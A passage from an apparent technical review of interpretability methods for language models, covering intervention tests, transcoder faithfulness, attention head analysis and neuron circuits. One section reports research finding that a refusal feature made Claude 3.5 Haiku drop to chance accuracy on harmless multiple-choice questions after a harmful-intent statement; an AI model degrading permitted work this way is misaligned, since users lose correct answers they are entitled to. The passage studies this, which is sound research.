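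4. Repeat each test with 100 random sets of features that match the real ones in number, layer, token position and influence. If the researcher searches for the best strength with the real features, the random ones should get the same search.
5. Test the path by suppressing "Tokyo" while holding "Japan" at its original value.
6. Measure the effect at several strengths, for example at factors of 0.75, 0.5, 0, −1 and −2. A gradual change that begins between 1 and 0 is better evidence than a sudden one at −2, because the weaker factors stay closer to the activations the model normally has.
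7. Look for side effects on other prompts. Some should occur if the labels are right: replacing "Japan" with "Thailand" should also change the answer to a question about the country's language. Questions that have nothing to do with countries should stay the same.
8. Report every graph, prompt and setting tried, including those that failed.

A control with the same number of features isn't always a fair one. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) disturbed the features of a circuit in an image model and, as a control, the same number of random features outside it. At one noise level, the model's prediction error rose by between 1.45 and 3.40 for the circuit and by less than 0.006 for the random features. But features outside a circuit may have little influence on anything, so it is useful to match the control features by influence too.

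Suppose the currency experiment gives these results on the 40 new capitals:

| Test | Result | Result for random features |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the country features when the city is suppressed | 60% | 2% on average |
| Fall in the "say" currency features | 35% | 9% at most |
| The same fall with the country held constant | 6% | Not tested |
| Swaps that produce the new currency | 26 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
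| Swaps that also change the language | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit alone | 0.30 | 0.02 on average |

The 60% fall in the country features is close to guaranteed, so it is weak evidence. The 35% fall further along is informative, and none of the 100 random sets matched it (p = 1/101, or about 0.01). Holding the country constant removed most of the effect, which is good evidence for the path through the country. The change of language supports the label "Japan" over a narrower one such as "things to do with the yen".

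The circuit's faithfulness is only 0.30, so it is clearly incomplete, and the swap failed for 14 capitals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to respond to a failed test by revising either their hypothesis or the way they divided the model into parts. The model may store some capital–currency pairs directly, or the transcoder may lack features for some countries. A researcher could check for direct storage by looking for paths that bypass the country features in the graphs for those 14 capitals.

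These results support the claim that the model often identifies the country before it names the currency, and that the features found contribute to that step. They don't establish that the model always works this way, or that the graph shows everything involved.

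## Does the replacement model reach its answers as the original does?

The currency experiment tests one path in one graph. All attribution graphs assume that the transcoders compute their outputs by the same steps as the MLPs they replace. Interventions can test this assumption. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test is partly independent of the transcoders, because researchers measure the effects in the original model, and effects predicted by a wrong graph would tend not to appear there.

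### Ablating every feature

Ameisen and colleagues ran this check on whole graphs. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed in the original model. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's own layer. They compared the size of each change, as a fraction of the later feature's normal activation, with the influence the graph assigned to that pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

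Influence also predicted how much ablating a feature changed the model's output. It was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the logit, which was better than the feature's activation. The intermediate steps in a graph therefore carry information about the original model.

Rank correlation is a weak test, though, because it compares only the order of the effects, not their sizes. If three features have influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the graph, and ablating them changes a later feature by 6%, 3% and 1%, the correlation is a perfect 1. It would still be 1 if one of those changes went in the wrong direction, because influence has no sign and the researchers took absolute values. Some agreement is almost guaranteed for pairs of features joined by a direct edge.

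*DifFRACT* ran a similar test in 2026 on FLUX.1, an image generator that processes image and text in separate streams. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They removed each one from the original model at a single position and measured the effect on the other 29, which gives 870 pairs per graph. The mean correlation was 0.68 for image-feature graphs and 0.55 for text-feature graphs, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

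These figures, from a very different kind of model and with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), are fairly close to 0.72. However, the graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in actual effect. Larger graphs helped only a little. On 30 of the targets, tripling the computation for each graph raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.69.

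### Disturbing both models in the same way

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the original model directly with the local replacement model. They made the same change to each model's residual stream at one token position, with attention patterns frozen in both, and measured how the change had spread by each later layer. Some of the changes came from altering an earlier feature, some were in the direction of a feature's encoder vector, and some were random.

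One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error can't be much below 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), so the effects at that layer differed mostly in direction and hardly at all in size.

After that, the gap grew with every layer. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its size became badly inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, normalisation divides by a larger number when the residual stream grows, which limits the effect of a large change. The local replacement model always divides by the number recorded on the unchanged prompt. If each layer exaggerated a change by 20%, the change would be about six times too large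 after ten layers (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

This result can be consistent with a correlation of 0.72 because the two tests measure different things. The ablation test depends only on the order of the predicted effects, so a prediction that is six times too large doesn't lower the correlation if the others are too large by a similar factor. It also covers only features in the graph, while the comparison of the two models covers the whole residual stream. Finally, the original model computes everything after the third layer in the ablation test, whereas in the comparison the replacement model computes its own response layer by layer, on activations its transcoders were not trained on.

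A graph can therefore be a good guide to which features matter even when it poorly predicts what happens ten layers after a change. That fits the case studies, where researchers usually predicted the right answer but had to search for the intervention strength that produced it.

### A transcoder that memorises what the model did not

Even if the replacement model reproduced the original model's outputs perfectly, that wouldn't show that it computes them through the same steps. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. The note, which Olah describes as very preliminary, gives an example small enough to inspect completely.

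The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these two features for each number.

Olah then repeated one input, the list p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the training data, much more than it would by chance. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that is active on p and writes p as its output, although the original model doesn't treat p specially. The sparsity penalty favours this feature because handling p in the ordinary way takes three active features and the memorised version takes one. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the penalty was.

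The difference appears when the input moves slightly away from p. Suppose the memorising feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the original returns (0.5, 1, 1, …). The memorising feature falls to 0.5 and writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …), so the second and third outputs depend on the first input.

Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorising feature but left some other features slightly distorted. A transcoder could also lower the penalty without matching how the MLP computes, by learning features with large weights that are barely active.

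Real transcoders match poorly on this measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the Jacobians of a PLT and the MLP it imitates had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, and nearly all of that came from features that closely copy a single neuron. This result is worrying but hard to interpret, because Olah expects superposition to blur the MLP's Jacobian, so even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match it fully. Shabalin and Piotrowski also did not test whether transcoders with low scores make wrong predictions about interventions.

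Researchers still often judge a replacement model by whether its outputs match the original's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of the kind it was looking for in its smallest model. It ruled out the transcoders as the reason because the replacement model chose the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. This agreement doesn't rule them out, because a transcoder can get the output right while leaving out a step, as Olah's example shows.

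### Why a cross-layer transcoder may skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also go wrong because their features can write to layers far beyond the one they read. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew the steps it used. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true, and each input is 1 for true or −1 for false.

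The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. Computing the answer therefore takes two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

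The researchers trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The CLT had no active features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. Each of these features wrote the final answer directly, so a graph drawn from this CLT would show the inputs leading straight to i.

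The sparsity penalty encourages this. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for one feature is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the activation, λ and c are constants, and ‖W‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Joining N vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, not N. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a length of 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9.

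The tanh function widens the gap because it never exceeds 1. With c · a = 1 and λ = 1, the penalty is 9 × tanh(1) ≈ 6.9 for the nine separate features and tanh(3) ≈ 1.0 for the single feature. In CLTs that keep a fixed number of features active, extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

However, a shallow shortcut usually needs many more features than a computation in steps, and a lookup table for ordinary language would be far larger than one for 16 inputs. The argument shows that training rewards shortcuts where they are available, but not how often they are available in a large model.

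### Signs of the same problem in language models

The researchers looked for two effects that would follow from the argument. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 under matched conditions. The CLTs often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers throughout. For Gemma-2-2B, they added up the positive edges layer by layer, starting from the first, in graphs for several dozen prompts. The total grew steadily with depth when they used PLTs, but features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of it when they used a CLT.

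Neither result is decisive. A CLT is supposed to merge repeated steps into the earliest layer where they occur, so a faithful one would also shift weight towards the early layers. The pattern is also not universal. According to the notes on training CLTs in the 2025 review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, the number of active features generally rose through the model and dropped sharply only in the last few layers.

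The two designs led to different explanations for another prompt, which makes it a more informative case. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard text attached to free software, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features lead to this answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "build" and "install". The researchers concluded that the model uses its general knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The CLT graph also has a "say sell" feature, but no counterpart to the verb-list features. The inputs to its "say sell" feature come mainly from features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. On its own, the CLT graph suggests that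 the model recites the licence from memory.

The verb-list features seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the researchers multiplied the features' activations by −0.7, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". When they did the same with an invented licence, the model favoured "publishing" and "printing", so the features aren't specific to the memorised text.

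This is good evidence that the CLT lacks a feature that can affect the model's answer. It is weaker evidence about the licence itself, since steering shows that the features can change the form of the verb, not that the model needs them to find "sell". The researchers accept that the CLT may be right that the model uses a lookup table, and that the PLT may have added steps that the model doesn't take.

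In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But several layers of the original model might compute such a feature together, in which case it wouldn't resemble any single neuron even if the connections were faithful.

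### Objections, and the case for CLTs

Some readers doubted that the XOR result matters. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole expression, so a CLT with one step is a legitimate solution. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original took two steps. The same reader thought the licence case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, although one case can't establish that.

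Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. A simplified lookup table with four features of the form ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3) provides one. It agrees with the original on all 16 inputs, but if a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original gives e = 2 and so i = 1, while every feature in the table is 0. The researchers would care about unfaithfulness even if it never led to a wrong prediction, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

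The case for CLTs rests largely on their shorter paths and higher replacement scores. Some of this advantage remains when CLTs and PLTs have the same number of parameters. In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that CLTs still generally scored higher, though PLTs were not dramatically worse. Shorter paths also help in practice, because if a PLT lacks one feature in a chain of seven, a researcher can't trace the chain back any further.

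These arguments don't resolve the objection, because skipping a real step would also shorten paths and could raise the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this risk in discussing their graphs for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph shows none of this, and they write that the CLT is unfaithful if the original model does work this way.

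Their direct comparison of disturbed models is more relevant, and it does not clearly favour either design. Both were about equally accurate on the direction of the effects. PLTs had the smaller error one layer later, but the errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLTs. So there is little reason to treat a PLT graph as the true one whenever the two graphs disagree.

### Changing the training, and checking a graph

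The researchers thought the most promising fix was to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors separately, which gives 9 instead of 3 for a feature that writes to nine layers. One person who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. The tanh function may partly explain this, because the single feature's penalty in the example above would rise only from tanh(3) to tanh(9), which are both almost exactly 1.

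Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut layer-to-layer connections from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. A feature could still skip a step within its five layers.

Other changes add a term to the training objective. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss" to help the transcoders' outputs work with the layers that follow. Without this loss, reconstruction error was still very low, but swapping in the transcoders moved the model's output further from the original's, especially in the final layers. Low reconstruction error alone is therefore weak evidence that a transcoder works with the rest of the computation. Training on the output doesn't reliably fix this, since it slightly lowered the replacement score in the GPT-2 experiment from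 the 2025 review.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead set each feature's encoder vector to the weights of a neuron before training, which raised the share of features that still resembled a neuron afterwards from 11% to 92%. This ties the transcoder more closely to the original MLP's neurons, but they did not test whether the resulting graphs better predict the effects of interventions.

To check whether an existing cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reaches an answer as the original model does, a researcher can draw a per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph for the same prompt and look for steps that appear in only one of the two graphs. Another warning sign is a layer where the CLT has almost no active features even though ablating the original model's MLP there changes the answer.

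An intervention can then test the suspected step if the researcher chooses the layers carefully. In the XOR network, the CLT feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 writes e = 1 and g = 1 in the first layer and i = 1 in the second. Constrained patching over both layers removes all three, so i falls to 0. The CLT graph predicts the same result, so the test does not reveal the skipped step. If the researcher removes only what the feature writes in the first layer, the CLT predicts that i stays at 1, but in the original network i falls to 0 because the second layer needs e and g to produce it.

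In a real model, a fall like this could also come from harmless repetition, in which each layer strengthens what the previous one wrote. Comparing the directions in which the layers write helps to tell which has happened. If the later layer writes in nearly the same direction as the earlier one, it is probably amplifying the same information, and a CLT can reasonably merge the two. If the directions are close to perpendicular, the earlier layer has probably computed something different that the later one uses, and the graph should show it as a separate step.

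## How can attention, silent features and errors be tested when the graph omits them?

An attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, shows only active features and leaves its error nodes unexplained. Any of these gaps can hide the main step of a computation. Comparing a cross-layer transcoder graph with a per-layer one doesn't reveal the missing step, because both have the same gaps.

### What the "Aunt Sally" graph leaves out

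In one prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, someone recalls visiting "Aunt Sally". The second sentence is about feeling sad and breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". In Ameisen and colleagues' graph, "Sally" features on the earlier token have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that attention copied the name from its earlier position, but not why attention drew on that position rather than on "visiting" or "sad".

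This is probably because "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence in this way. Researchers had already explained them in tiny two-layer models, so on this prompt the graph explains less than older methods did. Suppressing the "Sally" features wouldn't show why the model attended to that token, because the answer would weaken whatever the reason was.

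### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention. Each attention head computes a query vector at the position that receives information and a key vector at each position that could supply it. The dot product of the query and each key is the attention score for that key's position. A function called softmax then turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.

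Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ a_i b_j (u_i · W u_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, b_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, u_i and u_j are the features' decoder vectors, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. With invented numbers, the score between the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally" might be:

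| Query side (activation) | Key side (activation) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" (2) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |
| "Aunt" (2) | "First name" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Bias (1) | "First name" (2) | 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Errors | Errors | −0.2 |

The total score for "Sally" is 4. If the only other position has a score of 2, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, its score falls to 1 and its share to 27%. But its share would also fall to 27% if the other position's score rose to 5, even if the table stayed the same. Explaining an attention pattern can therefore require looking at the feature pairs at positions that received little attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify the important ones.

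They also had to find out which heads carry each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially. If each layer offers ten heads or a way past them, five layers allow 11⁵ routes, or about 160,000. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. A head's contribution to an edge from feature s to feature t, called its head loading, is then

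loading = a_s a_t (v_t · M v_s) × attention

where v_s and v_t are the features' vectors, M is the matrix that sets what the head copies, and the last factor is how strongly it attends from t's position to s's. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only this prompt.

### Labelling a pair and testing it

To explain an edge, a researcher finds the heads with the largest loadings and lists their strongest feature pairs. Each pair is labelled with its two feature labels and a sign that shows whether it raises or lowers attention. The list is readable only if a few pairs dominate. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair was much stronger than all the others.

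For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seem to combine a general tendency to attend to names with a stronger tendency to attend to the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle by copying information from the "Aunt" before it. The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title before a name" features on the key side.

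A single label rarely covers everything an attention head responds to, even on one prompt. For example, when the text says "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the "Mary" features match features for the token after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other.

To test a pair of features, researchers change one of them only in what the chosen heads read, leaving its other effects the same, and let those heads recompute their attention. Kamath and colleagues chose between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and removed "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key side at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

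The method also helps explain how the "opposite" features affect attention, which the original graphs couldn't explain. A limited set of heads carries the edges from "small" to "large". Suppressing "opposite" on the query side made the French word for "large" much less likely, and the model began to produce near-synonyms of "small" such as "faible".

Sometimes the model's answer depends on which attention heads carry an edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the decisive edges start from fairly general noun features on "banana", which don't explain why the answers differ. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads carries the edge when the colour fits the fruit and another set carries it when it doesn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side shifted attention between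 the two sets and changed the answer to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", with no clear sign that the model had first computed the sum.

### Why a stated harmful intent changed the answers

In ordinary multiple-choice questions, some attention heads match a "correct answer" feature on one option with a feature for needing to give an answer, then copy that option's letter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where this fails. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong option.

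They tested three explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model now represents the wrong option as correct | Compare "correct answer" activations on the two options | Higher on the right option in 93% of cases |
| The heads select the right option, but a later step reverses the choice | Compare the heads' attention to the two options | The wrong option often gets more |
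| Refusal features change where the heads attend | Suppress one such feature | Accuracy returns to 93% |

The feature in the last test is usually active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else instead. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked just as well. Since this left the feature's other effects in place, it is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

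This "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with "harm detection" features on the key side. It hardly interacts with the "correct answer" features, which the researchers had expected it to work against. At a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with the harm detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs, so it lowers attention to content that those features mark as harmful.

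The evidence for the role of harm detection is weaker. If harm detection on the right option keeps attention away from it, suppressing the feature there should restore the correct answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening the feature on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that several features and layers may be involved in detecting harm. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't characterise. Anthropic presents all of this as preliminary. Another clue is that the base model, before its training as an assistant, still answered every question correctly when the harmful statement was included.

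### What the same head does on ordinary text

Labelling an attention head from one task can be as misleading as labelling a feature from one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that shows what a head does across a large body of text. A user chooses a head, reads the passages where it attends most strongly and splits any connection into feature pairs. According to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), Neuronpedia now offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

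Luger and colleagues re-examined one of the heads that select answers. None of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue, where it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use it. The researchers suspect that these are all cases of one general behaviour, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test. The refusal feature may therefore affect more than multiple-choice answers when it acts through this head.

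Another head, known for measuring the width of a line of text, turned out to have two unrelated functions. It links the parts of long words, and it links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Luger and colleagues then tried different years in the same prompt. The head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the passages or the feature pairs.

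A third head seemed to attend between place names, for no obvious reason. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was in another country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the others.

This pattern was harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut this attention from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier head had written Zambian features onto the "a", so nobody could have explained this attention from the words alone.

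### Replacing attention with sparse parts

If one head does several jobs, smaller units might be easier to label, just as transcoder features are easier to label than neurons. A job might also be spread over several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this in *Progress on Attention* with multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using a mixture of the original heads' patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They count this as moderate evidence that jobs are spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues still know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

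Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain them. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained units that form their own. Their method, Lorsa, replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active per token. Each small head writes in a single direction, and its activation at position i is

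z_i = Σ A_ij v_j, summed over positions j up to i

where A_ij is the attention from i to j and v_j is the value the head reads at j. A labeller can therefore see both where a unit is active and which earlier tokens made it active. In 24 comparisons of automated interpretability scores, the Lorsa heads beat sparse autoencoder features in 6 and lost in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

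For "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits from 4 to 6, and one to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

Neuronpedia can now include such units in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Triangular nodes represent attention, and selecting one lists the feature pairs behind it. Like transcoders, these units may not be faithful to the model, because they could form their patterns for different reasons than the original heads do. Luger and colleagues add that if each unit writes in only one direction, copying has to be split among many units, because it can move almost any content.

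Another option is to change the model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrained GPT-2 to use 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 3.48 to 3.50. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than in the original model. For "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on "small", compared with more than forty in the original. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

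### Features that are silent because something suppressed them

A feature can matter because it is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for well-known names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +4 from the question and −6 from "known name" features. Its preactivation is −2, so its activation is zero. For an unknown name, the −6 disappears and the feature activates at 4. A researcher who suspects that a silent feature matters can add it to the graph and calculate its incoming edges as usual, but it is hard to know which of tens of millions of features to add.

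Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the choice of silent features by pairing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looking only at features active on at least one of the two. A feature active for Batkin but not for Jordan may be suppressed on the Jordan prompt, or it may respond to unfamiliar surnames. An intervention can distinguish these cases. If "known name" features suppress the feature, removing them from the Jordan prompt should activate it, even though the name hasn't changed.

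This works only if the researcher can guess which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more open search, in which researchers ablate active features one at a time and record which silent ones become active. That would miss a feature suppressed by two others when either is enough to keep it silent. If two features each contributed −6 in the example, removing either would leave a total of −2, and "can't answer" would still be silent. Gradients don't help here, because the silent feature is well below its threshold.

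### When error nodes hide the path

Errors can make a graph unreadable. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to find out how the model recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

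An error node has no label, but researchers can still patch it because it is a known vector at a known layer and position. They could subtract it from the MLP's output and check whether the refusal features weaken. If the features do weaken, the missing information passes through that point, though its content is still unknown. A graph for the same request in normal spelling could then suggest which features to look for, and interventions could show whether those features also matter in the scrambled version.

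Better transcoders have so far reduced the errors only modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared designs on 100 prompts with 360 active features per token. Its method raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a version that limits active features in each layer separately. In their 2025 review of attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues report that the best approach is to train transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the rest. They also found that adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders reduced the reconstruction error without improving replacement scores, perhaps because the connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

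If the dictionary lacks the right features, a method that doesn't need a dictionary may work better. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the features that queries and keys share without training an autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention scores between components of the model's own weights.

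## Should the nodes be neurons instead of transcoder features?

Researchers can also avoid a dictionary by using the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes. In 2025 the evidence was against this. Ameisen and colleagues found that features from both CLTs and PLTs were easier to interpret and gave better graphs than neurons whose activation passed a threshold. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features had more influence than neurons on whether a model expressed a fact, and distinguished related facts from unrelated ones more clearly.

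*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that Ameisen and colleagues, in their comparison, chose neurons by activation alone and never ran their gradient-based tracing on them. A strongly active neuron may have little to do with the answer, so this was a weak version of the neuron-based approach.

### Tracing a circuit through neurons

A neuron in Llama 3.1 computes two numbers from the residual stream, g and u. Its activation is

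a = g · σ(g) · u

where σ(g) is a gate that is close to 0 when g is very negative and close to 1 when g is large. The neuron then adds a times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the numbers in the MLP's output vector, after the contributions of all the neurons have been mixed. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other improvement was an attribution method called RelP, which scores every neuron in a single backward pass:

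1. Run the model on the prompt, and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and each neuron's σ(g).
2. Treat these recorded values as constants, so that the only nonlinear step left is the product of g and u.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each neuron's activation, halving whatever passes back through that product.
4. Multiply each gradient by the neuron's activation, or by the change in its activation if there is a contrasting prompt.

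The halving prevents double counting. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving gives 3 for each, which adds up to the correct 6. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many points between two prompts. It took ten backward passes in these experiments and usually found worse circuits.

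The researchers tested the method on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompt pairs such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). They ranked the neurons using 300 pairs, set all but the highest-ranked ones to their average activations, and measured the result on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With about 200, the circuit reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. The method also worked without contrasting prompts, so it can be used for attribution graphs, which usually have only one prompt.

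These circuits are more complex than the number of neurons suggests. The attention heads kept working throughout, so the neurons are not the whole mechanism. With the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons as a starting point, it also took about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour.

They then repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their threshold left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the most likely answer for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

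The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers who picked the 23 neurons already knew those groups, so some of the match comes from selection. A test on one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, without the negative factors that feature experiments often needed.

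### Many transcoder features copy neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may be learning many of the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in 13 open transcoders by looking for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single neuron. In the last third of the layers, such features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders. A researcher who labels a late-layer feature is therefore often labelling what is effectively a single neuron.

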